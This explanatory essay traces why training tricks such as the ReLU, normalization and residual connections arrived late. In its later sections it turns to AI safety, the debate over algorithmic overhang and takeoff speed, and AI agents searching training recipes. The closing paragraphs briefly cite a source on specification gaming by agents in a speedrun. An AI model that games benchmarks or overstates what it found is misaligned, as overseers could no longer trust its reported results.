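Earlier work also lacked two other parts of batch normalization. Ioffe and Szegedy had to send the gradient through the measured mean and variance, because their model blew up otherwise. Also, many networks of the 1990s learned from one example at a time, which left no variance to measure.

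In 1989, Fahlman and Lebiere's *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* described the problem that Ioffe and Szegedy later set out to solve with batch normalization. Because all the weights change at once, every hidden unit has to learn from inputs that keep shifting. Fahlman and Lebiere called this the moving target problem, and their solution was to train one unit at a time and then freeze it. So the motive for batch normalization was 26 years old, and the advice to centre and rescale signals was nearly as old, but the method itself was not invented until 2015.

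### Step sizes for each weight

In *Increased Rates of Convergence Through Learning Rate Adaptation*, Jacobs (1987) proposed giving every weight its own learning rate and changing that rate during training. His delta-bar-delta rule compares a weight's current gradient with an average of its earlier ones. If the signs agree, the rate goes up by a fixed amount, and if they disagree, it shrinks by a fixed proportion. In 1993, Riedmiller and Braun introduced RPROP in *A Direct Adaptive Method for Faster Backpropagation Learning*. RPROP ignores the size of the gradient and multiplies the step by a number such as 1.2 when the last two gradients have the same sign and by 0.5 when they don't.

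Both methods assume that each gradient comes from the whole training set, and Willamette University's *Delta-Bar-Delta (Jacobs)* recommends the rule only for that case. With minibatches, the gradient's sign often flips by chance, and RPROP can push a weight in the wrong direction. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a weight whose gradient is 0.1 on nine minibatches and −0.9 on the tenth. The average is zero, so the weight should stay where it is, but RPROP moves it nine steps one way and one step back.

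Their remedy, rmsprop, divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. In this example the divisor is about 0.3, so the nine small gradients add up to 9 × 0.33 ≈ 3 and the large one cancels them. AdaGrad, which John Duchi and colleagues published in 2011, had already scaled gradients using their past squares, but it adds up all the squares, so the divisor can only grow and the steps keep shrinking, as the University of Edinburgh's *Learning Multi-layer Networks* explains. Adam combined rmsprop's divisor with momentum and a correction for the first steps.

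The supplement describes this trick as taking larger steps when tiny gradients keep pointing the same way, and says that "to our knowledge" Hinton first proposed it in 2012. In the lecture *Adaptive learning rates for each connection*, Hinton instead credits the method to Robbie Jacobs in the late 1980s. The description also doesn't fit Hinton's own method, rmsprop, very well, because rmsprop never checks whether successive gradients agree. In the lecture *Rmsprop*, Hinton tells his students that it does not adapt a separate learning rate for each connection. The supplement therefore describes a method from 1987 but gives the date of rmsprop.

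The supplement's date is therefore 25 years too late for the idea, but only about a year too late for a version that works on large datasets, where minibatches are essential. Jacobs recognized that the idea applied generally, since he wrote about backpropagation networks as a whole, but his rule could not have trained AlexNet without changes.

### Warmup and falling learning rates

In 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a network to tell apart two interlocking spirals of points. *Two Spirals*, the description file for that benchmark, records that they raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002 and the momentum from 0.5 to 0.95 over the first 1,000 epochs. When the gradient is steady, a momentum of 0.5 doubles the step and a momentum of 0.95 multiplies it by 20, so the effective step rose from 0.002 to 0.04. Training took about 20,000 epochs, so this phase lasted 5 percent of the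 run, within the range that language model developers use for warmup today.

Lowering the learning rate later in training is also an old idea. Course notes at Willamette University describe a schedule called search-then-converge, which divides the starting rate by 1 + t/T, where t is the number of training examples seen so far. The rate hardly changes at first, falls to half its starting value at t = T, and keeps falling. Both practices existed before 2016. Goyal and colleagues contributed a measurement of how much gradual warmup helped with minibatches of 8,192 images, a size nobody used in 1988.

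### Connections that skip layers

Plaut and Hinton mention in passing that connections can skip layers. Lang and Witbrock made heavy use of this. Their spiral network had three hidden layers of five units, and each unit received connections from every earlier layer. Fahlman and Lebiere's cascade-correlation network had the same pattern, but it grew during training. Each new hidden unit received all the inputs and the outputs of all earlier hidden units. Training adjusted its incoming weights until its output matched the remaining error as closely as possible, then froze them. These are the results on the 194 points of the spirals:

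| Network | Shortcuts | Epochs to learn the task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 5, 5 and 5 units, 138 weights | yes | 20,000 |
| Hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, 281 weights | no | 13,900 |
| Hidden layers of 16 and 8 units | no | 300,000 |
| Cascade-correlation, 15 hidden units on average | yes | 1,700 |

The first three rows used ordinary backpropagation, but with different learning rates and different standards for a correct answer, so they don't isolate the effect of the shortcuts. A larger network solved the problem without shortcuts. A reader in 1990 could reasonably have seen them as one of several ways to solve a toy problem.

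Fahlman and Lebiere did see a general use, writing that their method could build deep networks without the "dramatic slowdown" of deep backpropagation networks. Each new unit learned to correct the existing network's remaining errors, which resembles what a residual block does. But their method avoided backpropagation through the hidden layers, while He and colleagues used shortcuts to make it work in deep networks.

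### Who invented residual learning?

The timeline in Schmidhuber's *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025) starts with Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, in which a unit feeds back to itself through a weight fixed at 1.0. It continues through the LSTM of 1997 and highway networks to the residual networks of He and colleagues.

Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks in May 2015, seven months before the residual learning paper. A highway layer computes

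output = T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x

where H(x) is what an ordinary layer would compute, and T is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from x. The gates start out nearly shut to H, so each layer at first passes on most of its input. With such gates, Schmidhuber's group trained networks with hundreds of layers. If the two parts have separate gates and both gates are stuck at 1, the formula becomes H(x) + x, which is a residual connection. A 2016 paper, *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, accordingly treats the two designs as forms of the same thing.

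Schmidhuber argues that the shortcuts of 1988 don't count as residual connections, because those must have a weight of 1.0. With a weight far from 1.0, he says, the gradient would again vanish or explode, unless a gate that starts open keeps it under control. This is right for a chain of shortcuts, as He's team found in 2016 when it halved the shortcut signal at every block.

In an online discussion of the report, also titled *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern read the 1988 paper and doubted that the distinction was convincing. There is good reason for this doubt, because Lang and Witbrock connected every layer directly to the output. The gradient could therefore reach the first hidden layer after being multiplied by one shortcut weight, rather than one for every layer, so a weight of 0.5 would halve it whatever the depth. Later experiments support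 the point at moderate depth. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a 12-layer image model scored 3.22 bits per colour value (lower is better) without shortcuts, 3.09 with learned connections from each layer to the output, 3.07 with residual connections and 3.06 with both.

Directly connecting every pair of layers takes many weights in a very deep network, though. Fifty layers have 1,225 pairs, and each pair needs its own weights, while a residual connection needs none. Lang and Witbrock also stopped at three hidden layers, so they never tested whether their shortcuts would make a 50-layer network trainable.

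The requirement of a weight of exactly 1.0 is also a problem for Schmidhuber's own timeline. If a highway gate starts at T = 0.05, the layer passes on 95 percent of its input, and after 50 layers the direct path carries only 8 percent of the original input. He includes highway networks by making an exception for gates that start open, but this implies that a path can work without a weight of exactly 1.

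Kaiming He and colleagues did not present shortcuts as their invention. Their 2015 paper cites earlier uses, including Schraudolph's, and describes highway networks as concurrent work. They claimed that their shortcut differed because it has no parameters and never closes, and that they got better accuracy from networks of more than 100 layers, which highway networks had not shown. They later tested learned gates on the main path, and the error rose, which supports the first point. *Residual LSTM* (2017) mentions another case in which gates fell short, a speech recognizer built from LSTMs with highway connections. It beat a plain one but made more errors with eight layers than with three.

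*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) credits He's team with making networks of 50 to 152 layers trainable, when earlier attempts beyond 30 layers had usually made results worse. This overstates the team's role in making deep networks trainable, because researchers had already trained highway networks with hundreds of layers, but the team does deserve credit for the results, because its residual networks won the ImageNet contest.

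Hochreiter has the best claim to the constant path and to the reason for it. His thesis was in German, which must have limited its readership, but one participant in the online discussion points out that a later English paper, co-written with Bengio, credits it. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber have the best claim to applying the idea to very deep non-recurrent networks, and He and colleagues to removing the gates and showing that depth helps on a hard task. Researchers were therefore slow to adopt shortcuts in general, which were invented early, but they took up the residual connection within months when its present form appeared later.

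## Was it hardware, data, software or neglect that delayed them?

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that Yann LeCun's group had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes, and tried to improve it with methods from the following 33 years. He kept the network at its original size, so the exercise shows how much better ideas alone could have helped a researcher in 1989.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

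The network has 9,760 parameters. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels for 23 passes, which took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop needed 90 seconds. The original images are lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then made these changes, each on top of the ones before:

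| Change | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| A loss based on the probability given to the correct digit | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW with a falling learning rate | 23 | 72 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, and ReLUs instead of tanh | 80 | 32 |

The last version would have taken almost 12 days to train on the 1989 workstation, instead of three. The fall from 82 to 32 errors is too large to be luck, but a small change such as 82 to 87 is weak evidence. Chance alone moves a count of 40 errors by about six either way, and Karpathy judged every change on the same test digits.

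Most of that gain came from changes other than the tricks that came into use between 2010 and 2017. Shifting the images removed the most errors. Switching the original network to ReLUs helped little on its own. The AdamW step included some weight decay as well as the falling learning rate. The 1989 network already had scaled starting weights. Karpathy left out residual connections and batch and layer normalization because he thinks they matter only in much larger networks.

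More data also helped. With 50,000 training images, errors fell to 54 using the 1989 methods and to 24 using the modern ones. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

### What the networks of 2015 would have cost in 1996

Residual connections help in deep networks, so they would have been useful earlier only if someone could have trained a deep network then. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (He et al.) describes its CIFAR-10 networks in enough detail to estimate the computation required. A layer of 3 × 3 convolutions with 16 input and 16 output channels, applied at 32 × 32 positions, needs 9 × 16 × 16 × 1,024 ≈ 2.4 million multiply-adds. All 20 layers of the smallest network need 40.6 million. A multiply-add is two operations, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training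 takes about 243 million operations per image. The full run of 64,000 steps with 128 images each takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

*AIPerf* (2020) reports a measured 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per epoch for the 50-layer ImageNet network, or 2.8 × 10¹⁸ for the usual 90 epochs. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* gives 10¹⁸ for the same run, but that figure includes only the forward pass.

Computers of the time ran at very different speeds. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system in June 1996*, each processor in the fastest machine at that time could do at most 300 million operations a second. Real programs ran far below such peaks. LeNet-5, the 1998 digit reader, has about 345,000 connections, and training it on 1.2 million images took 2.5 × 10¹² operations. This took two to three days on one 200 MHz processor, or about 12 million operations a second. Better code might have narrowed the gap. By contrast,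 TOP500 (1996) lists Japan's CP-PACS supercomputer, whose 2,048 processors together performed 368 billion operations a second on a standard test.

| Training run | Operations | One processor at LeNet-5's speed | One processor at 300 million a second | CP-PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 2.5 days | 2.3 hours | 7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 to 94% accuracy, 2024 recipe | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 11 months | 14 days | 16 minutes |
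| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5 years | 11 weeks | 1.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 6.2 × 10¹⁵ | 16 years | 8 months | 4.7 hours |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7,400 years | 300 years | 88 days |

Kaiming He's team compared plain networks of different depths, such as 20 and 56 layers, and found that the deeper ones did worse. On a single 1996 processor, that comparison would have taken ten months at peak speed and about two decades at a realistic speed. CP-PACS, then the world's fastest computer, could in principle have finished it in an afternoon, but a minibatch of 128 images is hard to divide among its 2,048 processors. Someone would also have had to reserve the machine for a method that many researchers were abandoning.

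The 2024 recipe in the table weakens the hardware explanation. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) compared it with the best result of 2011, 80.5 percent, which took 26 times as many operations. He therefore attributes the whole improvement to better methods. Some of those methods are simple. Choosing first-layer filters that remove the correlation between neighbouring pixels cut training from 45 epochs to 21, and initializing the later convolutions to partly copy their input cut it to 18.

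But finding such a recipe takes far more computation than running it. Jordan calculates that confirming a gain of 0.02 percentage points requires about 133 runs, which take 7.3 minutes in total on his graphics processor. At 300 million operations a second, they would take five years. Slow computers therefore held back the search for good methods, even where the finished method would have been practical to run.

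Finding the right starting weights needed much less computation. Passing one random input through 30 layers of 256 units requires about 2 million multiply-adds, which would have taken a third of a second at LeNet-5's speed and under 20 seconds on the 1989 workstation. Anyone who tried it would have seen the signal vanish or explode before any training began. Slow hardware can explain why few people wanted 30 layers in the 1990s, but it doesn't explain why they lacked the scaling constant that keeps the signal stable.

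### Old methods on a faster machine

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, did the reverse of Karpathy's experiment. They used tanh units and plain gradient descent, one image at a time, without momentum or pretraining. They added a graphics card, which ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, and a new set of distorted digits for every epoch. A network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights misread 0.35 percent of the MNIST test digits, the best published result at the time. Training took 114.5 hours and would have taken about six months without the card.

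This result is the strongest evidence for hardware, because the methods were old. It also shows that pretraining and the ReLU weren't necessary for this task. It is weaker evidence that careful starting weights were unnecessary. The team drew all weights between −0.05 and 0.05 regardless of layer width, much like the careless practice of the 1990s. But with their stretched tanh and 1,000 units per layer, this range multiplies the signal by about 1.04 per layer. Their network with nine hidden layers of that width therefore started out almost perfectly scaled, apparently by luck, and reached 0.44 percent error.

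*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that ideas often win because they suit the available machines and software. Neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handled inefficiently because all the data had to pass through one narrow channel to memory. Several special machines of the 1980s and 1990s were better suited to the logic programs that dominated AI at the time. Chips made for neural networks, such as an analog one from 1991, were too expensive to revise and had no mass market. Graphics processors, though developed for games and film, could do matrix multiplications in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same with two cores and four graphics processors.

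Hooker's argument explains why deep networks arrived late better than it explains the delay of each trick. It does account for the delay of residual connections and large-minibatch warmup, which had little use without fast parallel machines. But a ReLU takes less computation than the sigmoid it replaces, so hardware poorly suited to neural networks should have made it more attractive. Hooker also acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

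### Software

Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly programmed in Lisp and Prolog, which suited logic better than neural networks. Hooker reports that most people who built neural networks wrote them in low-level languages such as C++, and that more tools became available only in the 2000s, with Lush and Torch. Programming a graphics processor was even harder. According to Cireşan and colleagues, programmers had to write their calculations as drawing operations until 2007.

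Software matters most for tricks with a complicated backward pass. Batch normalization, for example, has to send the gradient through the mean and variance of a minibatch, which is easy to get wrong by hand. Automatic differentiation removes that work by deriving the backward pass from the forward pass.

But some researchers had such software early. LeCun's group built the 1989 network with a simulator from 1988 that let users assemble networks from ready-made parts, much as current libraries do. The simulator was written in a form of Lisp, so the programming language was not an absolute barrier. By 1998 each part of the group's system came with its own backward step, and the group had noted that a part that outputs the smallest of its inputs trains well despite its kinks. The same reasoning covers the ReLU, which outputs the larger of its input and zero, so the group had already answered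 the obvious theoretical objection to it and could have tested it in an afternoon. Poor software probably slowed the spread of the tricks more than it slowed their discovery.

### Data

In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt ranked getting the largest possible training set above every other practice, including the choice of a convolutional network. They enlarged theirs with distorted copies of the images, as LeCun's group had done in the 1990s. This works well for digits, because a slightly bent 7 is still a 7, but distorting a few thousand photographs can't make them a good sample of everything photographs can show.

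Large labelled collections were expensive before the internet supplied both the pictures and the workers. According to Understanding AI, Fei-Fei Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label ImageNet's pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that was then a couple of years old, cut this to two years. Li also met resistance to the idea, and recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

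The shortage of data most directly affected large networks, because they memorise small training sets. It could also have hidden the value of some tricks. Test sets with a few equally common classes may have hidden Adam's value, and the ReLU's advantage over tanh was small on MNIST but large on harder images.

### Neglect

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who doubted neural networks until 2012, wrote in Communications of the ACM that only a few "true believers" kept working on them through the 1990s and 2000s. They worked largely on learning from unlabelled data, which brought little success on the benchmarks others cared about. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. This doesn't prove prejudice, since the papers may have been weaker, but it gave authors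 a reason to work on something else. Schmidhuber also remembers an LSTM paper being rejected.

Even experts expected little of backpropagation. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of the support vector machine, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks trained with it. Hinton tells this story in his 2012 course lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*. He also says that he, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981 and tried it on one problem. They understood the method as well as anyone, but they dropped it when the results were poor. When Hinton returned to it in 1985, it worked well.

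The belief that deep networks needed pretraining had a similar effect between 2006 and 2010. Cireşan and colleagues asked about large, plainly trained networks, "Why is there no literature on this?" Part of their answer was that deep networks hadn't seemed to beat shallow ones, and that gradients were known to vanish. They suspected that the networks might only need longer training, but this was impractical to test on an ordinary processor, so neglect and slow hardware reinforced each other.

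Hinton mainly blames slow computers and small datasets. In a 2012 lecture, he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, but added that the starting weights were typically too small. In a later list, quoted in slides from the University of Waterloo, he said that computers had been millions of times too slow and that the field had also used the wrong activation function. Half of that list is neglect, since the field could have fixed the weights and the activation function without better equipment. Blaming slow computers suits Hinton, who had championed neural networks for decades, so his admission of the other two causes is more persuasive.

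*Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy's follow-up to his experiment, gives most of the credit for the 2012 breakthrough to the engineers who made chips faster and disks bigger, wrote CUDA (Nvidia's tool for programming its graphics processors), and built Google's image search and Mechanical Turk. This is convincing for AlexNet as a whole, but it doesn't settle why a simple change such as the ReLU took so long.

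### The likeliest cause for each trick

Normalization is the hardest trick to assign to a single cause. Batch normalization needs minibatches, which were rare in the 1990s and became the natural choice with graphics processors. But layer normalization works without minibatches, so their rarity can't explain why it was absent too. Learning-rate schedules were hardly late at all. LeNet-5 was trained with a learning rate that fell in five stages from 0.0005 to 0.00001.

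Whether a network needs warmup depends on its depth as well as the minibatch size. Kaiming He's team had to train its 110-layer network at a tenth of the normal learning rate for about 400 steps to get it started, while its shallower networks trained without warmup.

| Trick | Likeliest cause of the delay | Evidence that would overturn this |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Neglect: it needed no new equipment, but researchers had little reason to try it | Networks and datasets of the mid-1990s, retrained with well-scaled ReLUs, show no gain |
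| Scaled starting weights | Little demand for depth: a nearly correct rule existed by 1998 | A ten-layer network that fits on a 1996 workstation clearly beats a two-layer one, which would point to neglect |
| Batch and layer normalization | Late invention, helped along by minibatches and deeper networks | Normalization clearly speeds up networks of 1990s size, which would point to neglect |
| Residual connections | Hardware: the benefit appears at depths that took months or years to train | A clear gain in networks with fewer than ten layers |
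| Adam | Data: small sets with equally common classes hid most of the benefit | Repeated runs on 1990s tasks in which Adam clearly beats well-tuned SGD |
| Warmup | Hardware: few people trained very deep networks or used hundreds of processors | A clear gain with small minibatches in shallow networks |
| Cosine schedule | Hardly any delay: falling learning rates were in use by the 1990s | A large gain over the stepwise schedules of the 1990s on networks of that size |

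## Does the late arrival of these tricks mean that more simple gains remain?

Some people conclude that because a trick as simple as the ReLU took decades to arrive, the fixes that would make advanced AI safe may take decades too. Another conclusion is that some trivial change is still waiting to be found, and that whoever applies it could suddenly get far more out of existing chips, a situation called an algorithmic overhang. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues against this, saying that companies with a lot at stake look for simple, powerful changes all the time, so a large one can't stay unused for long.

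These conclusions require different amounts of evidence. A few cases of people missing something simple are enough to support the safety warning, which is only that people shouldn't count on a quick solution. The overhang claim holds only if a large unused gain exists today, and Christiano's holds only if there is almost none.

### What the delay implies for safety

If Anyone Builds It argues that doing AI right will probably take many insights. Even simple insights can take decades of failed attempts, and nobody can count on researchers finding one within two years of its becoming important. So if the mistakes made along the way could kill everyone, developers can't be allowed to learn by making them. Developers may protest that they have no other way to find the solution, but the book argues that this is a reason to shut their work down.

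The history supports the cautious form of the second step. Networks trained by backpropagation went two decades without the ReLU, for no good technical reason. But the website's examples are all tricks that arrived late, and other tricks came quickly. At the start of 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues saw deeper networks do worse than shallower ones, and they published residual connections by December.

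That quick success may be the stronger example for the website's argument. Hardly anyone could have noticed the problem before they could train networks of 30 or 50 layers, so even the fastest fix in this history came after the failure. If some safety problem appears only in systems more capable than people, a delay of one year could be too long. The argument then depends mostly on the premise that nobody would survive the first failure. Training tricks provide no evidence about that premise, since a failed training run only wastes some time and electricity.

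Safety research also has no quick test for whether a much more capable system would be safe, whereas a researcher can find out within hours whether a new activation function lowers the loss. This makes long delays more likely for safety than for training tricks. However, safety researchers can already experiment on capable models, while a researcher in 1995 could not experiment on a 50-layer network.

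### Christiano and Yudkowsky on simple changes

The overhang question was part of a 2021 debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the book that the website accompanies. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the debate. Christiano expects gradual change because he thinks anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it doubled within one, but he gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance.

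Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. He also argued that many inventions came from finding "the secret sauce". The Wright brothers, for example, did not build a larger version of a plane that had failed to fly.

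Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could go unused for a long time. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that forgets to have a sales department. Its sales would jump when it opened one, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything. AI companies are trying hard to make their products useful, so if a trivial change made a product ten times better, they would make it. Yudkowsky agreed that selecting for generality should change the curve but saw no reason for it to become smooth.

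Researchers in the 1990s were also competing for lower error rates on handwritten digits, yet they didn't use the ReLU. This is still compatible with Christiano's view, which is about tenfold improvements, because the gain they missed was small on the problems they cared about. When Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit reader, the ReLU alone helped little, and all his modern methods together cut the errors by about 60 percent.

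Near misses give Yudkowsky's view better support. He notes that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, highway networks had nearly all the ideas of residual networks seven months earlier, but residual networks became the standard. A design's influence can therefore jump when it crosses some threshold. The jump in performance was much smaller. Residual connections lowered the error of a 34-layer network by 3.5 percentage points in tests by He and colleagues.

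### Would a larger field have found them sooner?

Suppose each researcher has a small, independent chance every year of trying an idea properly. If it takes 20 years on average for one of 300 researchers to do so, that chance is one in 6,000 per person per year, and 30,000 researchers would need about ten weeks. On this model, the delays of the 1980s and 1990s are almost no evidence about whether simple gains remain today.

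Having more researchers does not guarantee that the remaining simple gains will be found, because researchers do not work independently. They read the same papers and copy the same settings, so a mistaken belief can keep all of them from trying an idea. Between 2006 and 2010, for example, many people thought that deep networks needed layer-by-layer pretraining, and adding more people who thought so would not have helped.

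Improvements have still been slow to arrive in the past few years, even though the field is much larger. OpenAI's 2020 advice on balancing model size and training text went uncorrected for two years, Muon came six years after the related optimizer Shampoo, and papers on new optimizers kept using GPT-3's poor AdamW settings for years.

So a large, well-funded field still overlooks simple changes, but for years instead of decades, and the gains from these were less than a factor of four. Because the list includes only changes that somebody eventually found, it is better evidence of how long oversights last than of how large the remaining gains are.

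Magic, an AI company, makes the larger claim that its training recipe is ten times as efficient. If that is true, it partly supports both sides, because a tenfold gain remained in the 2020s and a company searched for it and found it. But Magic is describing its own product, and several published twofold gains shrank when others tested them.

In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much work further gains take in the NanoGPT speedrun. Two prolific contributors said in interviews that a 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours, which is $2,400 of work at $150 an hour. An AI model's estimates from the contest's records were similar. The effort per improvement seems to have stayed about the same since January 2025, which surprised METR because people should find the easiest improvements first. At that rate, cutting the record time from 2.9 minutes in January 2025 to 1.43 in March 2026 took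 about 1,100 hours, roughly seven months of one person's work.

Two interviews are weak evidence, and the steady pace did not predict what came next. METR's calculation started from a record of 85.56 seconds. By the end of October, Brunborg's run with a table of short token sequences took 6.7 seconds. This is an example of an overhang, because an old, simple idea helped make training almost 13 times faster on the same hardware after dozens of people had searched for two years. But the gain may not carry over to large models.

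### Do gains that need scale leave anything to find cheaply?

Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grow with compute, so a lone programmer with one graphics card is less likely to find the next large gain.

An overhang is no less likely if the remaining simple gains appear only in large runs. An overhang depends on what existing hardware could do with a better method, and there is an enormous amount of that hardware. A change that helps only in large runs, and that nobody has yet tried in one, would be worth most to those who own the most chips. The few companies with large clusters are the ones that could find it, and Christiano expects them to look hardest.

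Small experiments can sometimes reveal a gain of this kind, if the researcher runs several of them. Suppose a new method's efficiency relative to the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the transformer's did against the LSTM:

| Operations used for training | Efficiency of the new method relative to the old |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1/8 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1/4 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1/2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 |
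| 10²⁰ | 16 |
| 10²² | 64 |

Suppose a new method is half as good as the existing one at 10¹⁵ operations. A researcher who tests only at that size would drop it, but additional tests at 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ would show that the gap narrows as compute grows. All three tests together use a tiny fraction of the compute in a run of 10²² operations. The trend may not continue that far, but it would justify a larger test. Most papers test a new method at only one size, which would not reveal the trend.

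Another objection to the whole finding about scale is that the methods in use suit large runs because researchers looked for methods that work at that scale. After 2017 most of the money went into bigger training runs, and researchers kept the changes that helped there. Hardly anyone looked for methods that make the best use of a little compute, so such methods may be scarce more because of where researchers looked than because of what is possible.

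Some evidence supports this reply. People who concentrated on small networks found many improvements, as Jordan did with CIFAR-10. METR (2026) cites two estimates of how much easier it has become to match GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. One is that it is now about 75 times cheaper, and the other is that it is about 700 times faster on the same hardware, counting faster arithmetic and attention code. The ReLU was also useful without large networks, since it helped Nair and Hinton's networks with a single hidden layer.

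But gains found on small networks often don't carry over to larger ones. METR expects speedrun ideas to carry over if their value grows with scale, as it may with Muon, and expects most of the others not to. The reply is therefore most convincing for models that take little compute to train and have modest ability. A neglected method could cause a sudden jump at the frontier only if it worked well with little compute and kept its advantage with a lot of it. Nobody has searched widely enough to rule out such a method.

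### What AI agents find when they search

AI agents can now edit training code, run it and keep the changes that help, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. If small, simple changes to current recipes could still bring large gains, these searches should find them.

Karpathy's autoresearch, from early 2026, used an agent to look for improvements to his nanochat project. About 700 experiments produced about 20 useful changes to code that an expert had already tuned by hand. Together, the changes made training 11 percent faster, or around half a percent per change.

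The company Prime Intellect ran a much larger search on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and related settings. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of processor time. The better one, based on Claude Opus 4.7, cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 percent. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, many of which came from other contestants' recent submissions. In a stage where every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

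That failure is weaker evidence about remaining gains than it seems, because the agents searched badly in some ways. When they tried a new optimizer, they didn't always retune the learning rate first, and Prime Intellect doubts that all the methods they dropped deserved to be dropped. They also kept adding parts and rarely tried removing any, although one thorough round of removals saved about 20 steps. At one point the Claude agent wrote in its log that "every marginal lever" was exhausted, when its best recipe needed about 3,100 steps. The same project later reached 2,930, and a human contestant has since claimed 2,600.

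For a follow-up, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company cut off internet access, because it suspected that reading other people's submissions had kept the agents from thinking of anything else. It launched 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting more than a week, each on eight graphics processors. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. These are some of the best results that Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists:

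| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record of 2,600 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 beat the human record from May by a wide margin without reading anyone's code, but Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. The winning techniques all resembled published ones, which the models could have learned about in training. Almost all the models found the same good ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they ran better experiments, repeating borderline tests and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe.

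Tuning one setting at a time can stop helping long before the possible improvements run out. When single changes stopped helping Fable 5, it tested pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. A search that tries one change at a time can't find these pairs. A hundred candidate changes make 4,950 pairs, about six times as many as the 811 experiments Fable 5 ran.

In a July note, METR defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress. Above that budget, the human is the better buy. METR started six agent runs from the 85.56-second record and spent more than $10,000. The gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but no horizon was above about $3,000. At $2,500 per percent, $3,000 buys a 1.2 percent improvement.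 Wasteful experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks that fixing this would hardly change the horizon.

The agents' gain of about 1 percent fairly reflected what small changes to the March recipe could achieve. A few months later, the 6.7-second run achieved a large gain with a recipe that differed more from it.

Agents working on other problems have mostly made the same sort of improvement. On the CIFAR-10 speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each gained about 23 percent, mostly by shortening an unnecessarily long training schedule, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that took a small language model trained only to continue text and trained it further until, on average, it matched or beat the developer's own finished version. They did this in 104 hours by recombining known methods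 and one another's models. In an April analysis, METR rated all four speedrun records that credit an agent alongside a human as shallow or moderate, but noted that recent human records were not very different. For one of the four, an agent called Station discovered that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled code, which human contestants had missed for months.

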